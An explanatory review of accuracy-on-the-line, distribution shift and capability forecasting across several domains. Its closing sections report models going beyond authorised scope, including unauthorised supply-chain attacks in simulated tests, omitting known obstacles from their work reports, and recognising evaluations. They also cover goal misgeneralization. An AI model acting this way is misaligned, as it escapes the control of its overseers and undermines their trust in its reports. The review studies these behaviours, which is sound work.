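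It is still unclear what the selected examples have in common. X-rays with no abnormal finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so the search did not simply pick one class. One group of lung-lining conditions was more common in the subset, at 68% against 61%, but that is a modest difference for so large a change in the trend. AI models asked to describe the subsets produced phrases such as "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, although all its OOD images are sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were unreliable.

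In one version of their abstract, they write that the usual positive trend is often an artifact of combining different kinds of example, but in the conference version they write only that it can be. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because average accuracy over a whole test set does rise with ID accuracy, and a user with a similar mix of examples would get that average. That average can still be a poor guide for a patient whose X-ray resembles those in the subset.

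### Whether benchmarks with a line can test for spurious features

Domain generalisation methods are meant to produce models that work on distributions absent from the training data, often by discouraging the use of spurious features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, a collection called DomainBed. With careful implementation, ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods.

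Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the line to the datasets. They argue that a test set can reveal reliance on a spurious feature only if using the feature worsens performance on that set. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) explain that this can happen if the feature's relation to the label reverses or if the feature becomes much noisier relative to its signal. In the regression example above, a noise variance of 1 on OOD data would not be enough, because the model with the spurious feature would still have the lower error. Under the conditions they derive, ID and OOD accuracy cannot have a strong positive correlation. A benchmark with a clear line therefore fails the conditions, and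 they call it misspecified.

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours, meets them. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), colour predicts the label in two groups of images and the opposite label in a third. Models that did well on the first two did badly on the third. When the researchers added training images with the reversed relation, the gap between the worst group and the typical one became much smaller, so whether a shift is a real test depends partly on the training data.

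*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a similar case in medicine, in which a model was trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs had already been treated with a chest tube, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, who most needs the diagnosis. If the test X-rays come from hospitals where treated patients are just as common, looking for tubes raises both ID and OOD accuracy, so the linear trend still appears.

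Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17 and the wildlife photos, and found that most showed the linear trend. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't show it and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between features and labels. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites related evidence from another benchmark, NICO++, whose measurements indicated that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

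Defenders of the older benchmarks can answer that this criticism applies to only one use of them. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will work on its patients needs test data that resemble those patients, whether or not relying on spurious features lowers accuracy on those data. If the linear trend holds for such data, ID accuracy is a sensible way to choose a model, and choosing by accuracy on a test with artificially reversed features could lead the hospital to a worse one.

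Ordinary training may also succeed for other reasons. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that special methods work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as in ColoredMNIST, while subtle shifts like those in DomainBed can weaken the conditions they need. Ordinary training could then match them even where spurious features do harm. With enough data, even a planted spurious feature made little difference. Ordinary training on 500 coloured digits scored 69%, compared with 82% for a model that saw the digits in grey, but with 2,000 digits the scores were 90% and 93%.

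A rule that favours benchmarks without a linear trend would favour some flawed ones, because noisy scores and near-duplicate test images can also destroy the trend. Whether a line appears also depends on the models tested. Miller and colleagues found scattered points on Camelyon17, which would make it a candidate for a well-specified test, but the 944 models in the OODSelect study had a correlation of 0.99 on one of the dataset's hospitals.

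OODSelect complicates the charge that standard test sets lack harmful shifts. If the models with the highest ID accuracy do worse on large parts of those sets, the sets do contain harmful shifts, and the overall average hides them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the full sets and reporting accuracy on the subsets separately, and they have released their subsets for this purpose. But researchers could gradually tune their models to a fixed, public list of examples, as some once suspected had happened with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Making a new list requires new labelled data and the predictions of hundreds of models.

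## Linear trends in language, tabular data and other tasks

Most evidence for the linear trend comes from images. Researchers have since looked for it in question answering, tables of personal and medical records, and language model pretraining, where the relation is close but not always linear.

### Rebuilt test sets for question answering

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) dates from 2016. Each example has a passage from Wikipedia, a question about it and an answer that appears word for word in the passage. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and a model answers "Kennedy", all of the model's words are right, but it gave only a third of the words in the correct answer. F1 for that question is the harmonic mean of these two shares, 1 and 1/3, which is 0.5. The model's overall score is the average F1 over all questions.

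Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD. One uses other Wikipedia articles from the list sampled for the original dataset. The others use New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team matched the original passage lengths and reused the instructions and interface for crowd workers, so that little besides the text's source would change. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

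| New test set | Average drop for models, in F1 points | Drop for people | Slope in percentages | Slope on the probit scale | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The new Wikipedia set serves as a control, showing how much scores fall when someone repeats the procedure with the same source. People scored 92.4 on it and 92.1 on the Amazon reviews, so the reviews were hardly any harder for them. BERT-Large, a widely used model, scored 90.8 on the Wikipedia set and 80.8 on the reviews.

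As with the image benchmarks, the slopes depend on the scale. BERT-Large lost 11.9 points between the original test and the Amazon reviews, while BiDAF, an older model, lost 21.0. On the probit scale, their losses were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.59.

Miller and colleagues find no evidence of adaptive overfitting. The slope of 0.92 on the new Wikipedia set could reflect a small amount, since an adaptivity gap that grew with model accuracy would push the slope below 1. BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on this set, while the best model, XLNet, lost 2.7. But the human testers also lost 2.7 points, and they had not been tuned to the old test. Faulty questions and answers in the new set are a more likely cause of at least part of the drop. When the team removed those they could find, the models gained 0.86 points on average.

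XLNet is also an exception to the trend. It lost almost 10 points on the New York Times articles, far more than other models with similar SQuAD scores. A variant, XLNet-123, scored within 0.2 points of XLNet on the original test but beat it by 4 points on the Amazon reviews. The team suspected unusual punctuation characters, but XLNet's score on the news articles still dropped after they were replaced. Although the linear fit was close overall, the top model on the leaderboard did much worse on the news articles than the fit predicted.

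The team also tested whether differences in the kinds of question in each set could explain the drops. They measured every model's score on each kind of answer in SQuAD, such as names, dates and adjectives, and recalculated its average using the mix of answers in the new set. On Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual loss was 14. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and differences in the type of reasoning required predicted almost none. These categories may be too coarse, but nothing the team measured explains why models do so much better on newspapers than on product reviews.

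More varied training data helped some models. The team tested competition entries trained on SQuAD and five other question-answering datasets. The best entry, Delphi, beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon and was well above the linear trend, but many others stayed close to it.

The linear trend was weaker on adversarial data. Researchers had earlier attacked SQuAD models by adding a misleading sentence to each passage, choosing whichever of up to five candidates lowered a given model's score most. On this data, R² was 0.82 on the probit scale, lower than for any of the four natural test sets.

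### Fine-tuned, few-shot and zero-shot models

By 2022, people could get answers from a language model without training it on SQuAD at all. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including the four rebuilt sets. The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, and the team adapted them to the task in several ways:

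- **Full fine-tuning.** The model trains on all of SQuAD and learns to mark where the answer starts and ends. These models set the baseline trend. Three different architectures followed it equally well, and size had little effect on effective robustness.
- **Few-shot fine-tuning.** The model trains on a small number of SQuAD examples. Models that learned to mark the answer stayed near the baseline, while those that learned to write it out in response to a prompt were above it.
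- **In-context learning.** The model sees a few worked examples in its input, but its parameters do not change. These models were well above the baseline.
- **Zero-shot use.** The model sees only the passage and the question. These models were also well above it.

Methods that train only a small share of the parameters made no noticeable difference to robustness, and neither did two methods designed to improve it.

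The advantage of in-context learning is smaller than it looks in the plots. The best fine-tuned model scored about as well as the best in-context model on the other datasets, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Fine-tuning seems to raise SQuAD scores without a matching gain on other datasets, which lowers effective robustness even if the model gets no worse on them. SQuAD is also not in-distribution for a model that never trained on it, and a similar problem affects zero-shot CLIP. Consistent with this, increasing the number of training examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024 improved their SQuAD scores and reduced their effective robustness.

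The main comparison averages over all 15 datasets, which hides some exceptions. On SearchQA, which uses quiz-show questions with passages from web searches, the trend was flatter, so a given gain on SQuAD came with a smaller gain there. Most zero-shot and in-context models also had no advantage on SearchQA. On DROP, whose questions can require arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 on SQuAD and then much faster, so a line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated the stronger models' scores.

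### Why tables may be different

In tabular data, each row describes a case, such as a person, and a model predicts one column, the label, from the others. Those other columns usually leave out much of what determines the label. Where a photograph was taken doesn't change whether it shows a dog, but two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn very different amounts in California and in Puerto Rico.

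Researchers distinguish changes in the inputs (X-shifts) from changes in how the label depends on them (Y|X-shifts). A classifier that predicts class c for input x is right with probability P(c | x), and its accuracy is the average of this probability over all inputs. An X-shift changes only how much weight each input gets in the average. If one model is at least as accurate as another on every kind of input, it remains at least as accurate overall under any X-shift.

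A Y|X-shift changes the probability of each label given the features. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain profile earn more than $50,000 in the training state, but only 40% do in another state. A model that answers "yes" for this profile is right 60% of the time in the training state and 40% in the other. A model that answers "no" is worse in the training state, where it is right 40% of the time, but better in the other, where it is right 60% of the time. For this profile, learning the training data better therefore lowers accuracy on the new data. The order reverses only because the share fell below 50%. If it had fallen from 90% to 60%, "yes" would still have been the better answer in both states. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) makes the related point that under such shifts the training data may provide little information about the new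 distribution.

### What TableShift measured

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The shifts include new regions, schools and types of health insurance. The accuracy of a well-tuned standard method fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly.

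ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 (an R² of about 0.66). Gardner and colleagues describe this as a linear trend, but unlike the trend on ImageNetV2, it pools results from all the tasks. Some tasks are easier than others on both distributions, which is enough to create a correlation. Suppose models score about 60%, 75% and 90% on three tasks and lose 5 points on each under a shift. The pooled correlation will be close to 1, even if the better models within each task do slightly worse on the new data. The team also kept only the version of each method with the best ID validation accuracy, which leaves few points per task and a narrow range of scores.

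The four tasks in which the share of "yes" labels changed most were the furthest from the pooled trend. A regression on both ID accuracy and this change explained more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Using the regression for prediction would require knowing how common each label is in the new data.

Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between Y|X-shifts and the size of the drop, which seems to contradict the argument that these shifts matter most. But some of the label shift they measured may be Y|X-shift, because the share of "yes" labels is the average of P(yes | x) over the inputs and can change only if the inputs or their relation to the label changes. They also suggest that X-shifts may cause much of the remaining drop, because changes in the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the inputs. This is weak evidence, since a fixed model's predictions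 depend only on its inputs and would change with them whatever happened to the labels.

Methods meant to improve robustness did reduce the drop on some tasks, but mostly by lowering ID accuracy and not by raising OOD accuracy.

### A high R² from models that had stopped working

*Data Curation Matters* shows that an apparent trend in tabular data can be an illusion. The researchers trained 934 model configurations on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on records from five other places, including Puerto Rico. They also turned each record into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into a text embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers), and trained the same configurations on the embeddings.

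Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, giving the same answer for every person. A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all models that collapse to the same answer land on the same point in the plot. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% of the configurations had collapsed on both test sets. R² was much higher than for the same configurations trained on the original table, although the models that had not collapsed showed no linear trend.

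An invented example shows why. Suppose 60 collapsed models score 60% in California and 85% in Puerto Rico. Another 40 working models all score 80% in California, and their scores in Puerto Rico average 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The fitted line runs from the collapsed models to the average of the working models and has an R² of 0.91. Yet among the working models, accuracy in California does not help predict accuracy in Puerto Rico.

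Collapsed models can look like the best ones. In Puerto Rico, low incomes are so common that always predicting a low income gave some of the highest accuracies. Macro F1 reveals part of the problem, because a model that never predicts a class gets an F1 of zero for that class, but the misleading correlation remained. Counting how often each model predicts each class is a more direct check.

The collapse may be due more to the training settings than to embeddings in general. The researchers deliberately reused settings that had worked on the original table, and settings that suit a few columns may not suit 4,096. With one of the embedding models, 34 of 96 small neural networks collapsed on both California and Puerto Rico, while with another only 12 did.

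### Worst-group accuracy when the sources change

A dataset that combines several sources can itself contain a Y|X-shift. One hospital may contribute mostly notes from patients with a drug problem and another mostly notes from patients without one. A model can then learn to recognise each hospital's style of writing instead of signs of a drug problem.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reproduces this situation with clinical notes and online comments. In the training data, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other. In the OOD test, the researchers reversed the ratio but kept the overall share of each source and each label the same. If the two sources and the two labels were each split evenly, a classifier that predicted the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time on ID data and 20% on OOD data.

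The researchers trained a standard model with five random seeds on each of three datasets. The OOD scores varied widely between seeds, and worst-group accuracy on ID data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on OOD data. Five runs of a single configuration are too few and too similar to rule out a trend across a wider range of models, but they do show that picking the run with the best ID score would not have been a safe way to get a robust model.

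The size of the shift was a better predictor. When the researchers varied the ratio of labels between sources, worst-group accuracy changed linearly with the size of the shift, with an R² of 0.86 to 0.97. Discarding training examples until the source no longer predicted the label raised average OOD worst-group accuracy from 57% to 65%, and none of the more elaborate methods did better on average.

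### Loss-to-loss relations in pretraining

Before a language model learns any particular task, it trains on large amounts of text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss is often easier to predict than accuracy because it can fall steadily while a model's answers are still no better than guesses.

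Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that the model could reach with unlimited size and training data, which the team estimates separately. That leaves K and κ to fit. Subtracting E_y and taking logarithms gives

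log(L_y − E_y) ≈ log K + κ · log(L_x − E_x),

so the points lie on a straight line once one plots the logarithm of each loss above its minimum. The transformation does the same job as the probit scale does for accuracy.

Halving the gap between the loss and its minimum on one dataset multiplies the gap on the other by 0.5^κ. If κ is 1, the untransformed losses also follow a straight line. A κ above 1 means diminishing returns, because each further improvement on the first dataset brings a smaller improvement on the second, and a κ below 1 means increasing returns.

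The formula describes three comparisons. The first, which is closest to accuracy-on-the-line, compares one model's loss on its training distribution with its loss on other data. The second takes two models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of different kinds of text, and compares each model's loss on its own kind of text. The third compares such a pair on the same downstream test, and its results are noisier.

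The team trained 528 models on six datasets, some entirely code and others with almost none. For pairs of models, each tested on the kind of text it was trained on, the power-law exponent κ was between 0.88 and 1.13. Exponents this close to 1 make the curves nearly straight, but straight lines gave clearly worse predictions for larger models. The power laws also predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much computation as any model used in the fit. This is better evidence than a close fit alone, since a flexible curve can fit many patterns.

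When a single model trained on English web text was tested on code, the curve showed diminishing returns. Further improvement on English eventually did little for code, and the minimum predicted loss on code was well above what training on code would achieve. On multiple-choice tests, the curves often showed increasing returns.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what moves the curve, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They changed one part of the training, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve:

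- **Pretraining data** moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly.
- **The tokenizer**, which divides text into tokens, usually had a minor effect. To compare tokenizers fairly, the team measured loss per byte of text.
- **Architecture** had very little effect, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text by a quite different mechanism.
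- **Model size, context length and optimiser settings** had little or no effect.

Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in design. CLIP's robustness also depended mainly on its training data. The evidence on architecture is limited because many of the checkpoints come from the same training runs, and the team's own main models had only about 420 million parameters. One group of published models also departed from the curve, and the team did not establish why.

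Predicting a model's loss on a task is not enough to predict its accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers followed the power law closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

### Results by task

The R² values for question answering are on the probit scale.

| Task | Shift | Trend | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Miller and colleagues | New Wikipedia articles | Linear | R² = 0.99 |
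| Same | New York Times | Linear, with XLNet far below | R² = 0.96 |
| Same | Reddit and Amazon | Linear | R² = 0.94 for each |
| Same | Misleading sentences | Looser line | R² = 0.82 |
| Question answering, Awadalla and colleagues | 15 other datasets | Separate trends for different ways of adapting models | Consistent on most datasets, flatter on SearchQA and bent on DROP |
| Tabular prediction, Gardner and colleagues | New regions, schools and other groups | Linear across pooled tasks | Correlation of 0.81, which does not establish a trend within each task |
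| Income from text embeddings, *Data Curation Matters* | California to Puerto Rico | Misleading line | R² inflated by collapsed models |
| Text classification, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* | Reversed label ratio between sources | No reliable trend in worst-group accuracy | Five runs per dataset |
| Language-model loss, Brandfonbrener and colleagues | Other text, code and multiple-choice tests | Shifted power law | Accurate at 20 times the computation, noisier between downstream tests |
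| Language-model loss, Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Other text and multiple-choice tests | Shifted power law that depends mainly on pretraining data | Close, except for some models early in training |

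## Predicting how capable models behave outside the tested distribution

To use the linear trend, researchers need a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. ImageNet networks have the original validation set, but few people outside the company that made a general-purpose language model know what its training data contain. Contamination may put a benchmark's examples in one model's training data but not another's, so researchers can't classify the benchmark as in-distribution or out-of-distribution for all models. Zero-shot CLIP had already raised this problem for the ImageNet trend.

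People want to predict how well a capable model will do a task that nobody has tried it on (its competence) and what it will do when several behaviours fit its training equally well (its conduct). For example, an agent that meets an obstacle might stop and report it or find a way around a restriction. A model can be good at a task and still do it in a way its developers did not want.

### Why scores on many benchmarks move together

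Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on tests of general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

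Their explanation is that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, with an R² above 0.9. More computation improves almost every skill at once, so the scores rise together. The 80% figure therefore depends on which models are included, and a set of models of about the same size would probably show a weaker general factor.

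Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, go further and describe each model by a single number. Their formula is

score = σ(α · (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps updating.

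The formula closely resembles the skill-and-difficulty account of the ImageNet line, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and it leads to a straight line in the same way. If a single number captured capability, every pair of benchmarks would produce such a line on the logit scale, regardless of which was closer to the training data, so nobody would need an in-distribution test set.

### How well the fits predict new scores

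Real scores follow the formula only roughly. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.81 means a typical error of about 9 points. The team computed these values on scores it had used in the fit, so predictions of unseen scores would probably be worse.

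Ho and colleagues' test on held-out models is more informative. It uses time horizons estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The team fitted the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measurements, then predicted it for the rest. R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for predictions from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and a median of 0.62 across 18 individual benchmarks.

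This test has two weaknesses. Only about ten models were held out, and they were chosen at random, so the fit included both weaker and stronger models than most of them. An error of only 0.2 units in capability also changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of about two, and the ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

Predicting stronger models from weaker ones is harder. Ruan and colleagues tested this by fitting their formula to 47 models that had used no more training computation than Llama-2 7B, a small open model, and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that earlier researchers had thought appeared too suddenly to predict. The predictions were close, and much more accurate than predictions from training computation alone. The team also published its formulas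 in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. This later check is the best evidence for the method, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not exist yet.

The evidence is thinner for agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the results of the strongest models, but they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

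Specialised models are one source of prediction error. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Raising or lowering a model's capability score cannot correct errors that run in opposite directions on different benchmarks.

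Changes in training methods cause a different kind of forecasting error. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low, probably because it did not account for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They fitted two line segments to the whole history and found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Extending the earlier rate for one more year would have given a forecast about 0.34 units too low, a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

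Accuracy is even harder to predict on a benchmark that nobody has run yet, because its difficulty and slope are unknown. Even the first results may not help much. If every model scores close to zero, the benchmark could be slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

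ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Software called a harness shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

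With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories by replacing old material with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
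| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a difference of up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but about 3 points with the other.

The effect of the harness seems to depend on the model, so measuring it once may not be enough to correct every score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two settings raised an earlier model's score on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3%, which multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by about four. The same factor would raise Astra's 62.7% to 87%, but Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning effort. The comparison is rough because Astra's scores come from a different set of games.

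ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

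A prediction of a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness. The capability fits have the same problem, because many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used come from outside sources with varying setups. Those differences may account for some of the error in their predictions.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), researchers trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples like those used in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

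The team then tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that answers "yes" whenever the words match would score zero on these pairs, but the usual test could not distinguish it from a model that uses word order.

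More training of the same kind might not help a copy that has learned the shortcut. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies, which found that those using grammar and those matching words occupy separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter values with low training loss, separated from other basins by values with higher loss.

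Differences between training runs can also be due to chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a different task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data, so most of the variation came from the particular test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the runs. Sampling noise could not plausibly produce a range as wide as 0% to 66%.

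A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out ID data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treat this general problem as a weakness of the whole field. ID scores cannot reveal how differently the models will behave on other data. For example, if two models give different answers on 1% of ID inputs, their ID accuracies differ by at most one percentage point, but on new data consisting entirely of inputs like that 1%, one model could always be right and the other always wrong.

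### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues studied agents that learned a goal their designers had not intended, which can happen when several goals earn the same reward in training. For example, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin that always stands by the door may learn to carry rubbish to the door. If someone then moves the bin, the robot will still pick up the rubbish and avoid the furniture skilfully, but it will leave the rubbish by the door.

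Langosco and colleagues found such failures in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of automatically generated video games meant to teach skills that carry over to new levels. Small changes to the games were enough to create situations where the intended goal and the goal the agents had learned required different actions. More varied training reduced the problem because it included such situations.

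*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater competence may not improve a model's behaviour. An agent can plan by predicting the results of its actions and then judging how good those results are. Better predictions make it less clumsy in new situations, but if it judges the results wrongly, they also help it reach the wrong goal more reliably. Its behaviour would then get worse as its capability score rose.

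The training objective also affects which goal an agent learns, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In an invented example, an agent trains on 100 game levels, and the intended goal and an unintended one require different actions in only one of them. An agent with the unintended goal earns the full reward of 1 in 99 levels and nothing in the other, for an average of 0.99. A slightly clumsy agent with the intended goal earns 0.98 in every level, so training for the highest average reward favours the agent with the unintended goal.

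Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent earned. The first agent's largest regret is 1 and the second agent's is 0.02, so training to minimise the largest regret favours the second. In simple grid-world games, agents given standard training on randomly varied levels learned the wrong goal. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. These methods can help only if training includes at least one level that distinguishes the goals. The games are also much simpler than the settings in which people use language models.

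### Tests of whether language models stay within limits

Two tests from 2026 measured whether OpenAI's models stay within the limits of a task. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the authorised target. It reports the results in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives those results.

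| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | – | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an unauthorised attack | 0%, in fewer tests | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first test and much worse on the second. So even when two tests seem to measure the same tendency, conduct scores can depend on the situation at least as much as competence scores do.

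AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the difference may come from how often each model's attempts succeeded. If both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, success rates of 21% and 97% would produce the published figures without any difference in willingness. Competence does not excuse the attempts, though, and Astra sometimes carried out an action after reasoning that it was outside the permitted scope. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and acknowledged that the models' awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of their behaviour.

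OpenAI's result of 0% also has limits. With 300 independent cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the test may cover that kind of failure better than others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a statement to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

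One reason to expect more competent models to behave better is that following instructions is a skill. A model that misunderstands a restriction may break it by accident, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. The improvement on OpenAI's own test fits this view, but OpenAI also changed its pretraining data and the way it graded behaviour during reinforcement learning to improve Astra's alignment, so general competence may explain little of the gain.

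Later models give more reason to test conduct separately from capability. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after internal tests found it was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its authorised scope. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. However, the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it did only about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work.

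GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which weakens any prediction based on conduct tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, any test it recognises belongs to a different distribution from ordinary use, and adding more such tests will not reveal the difference.

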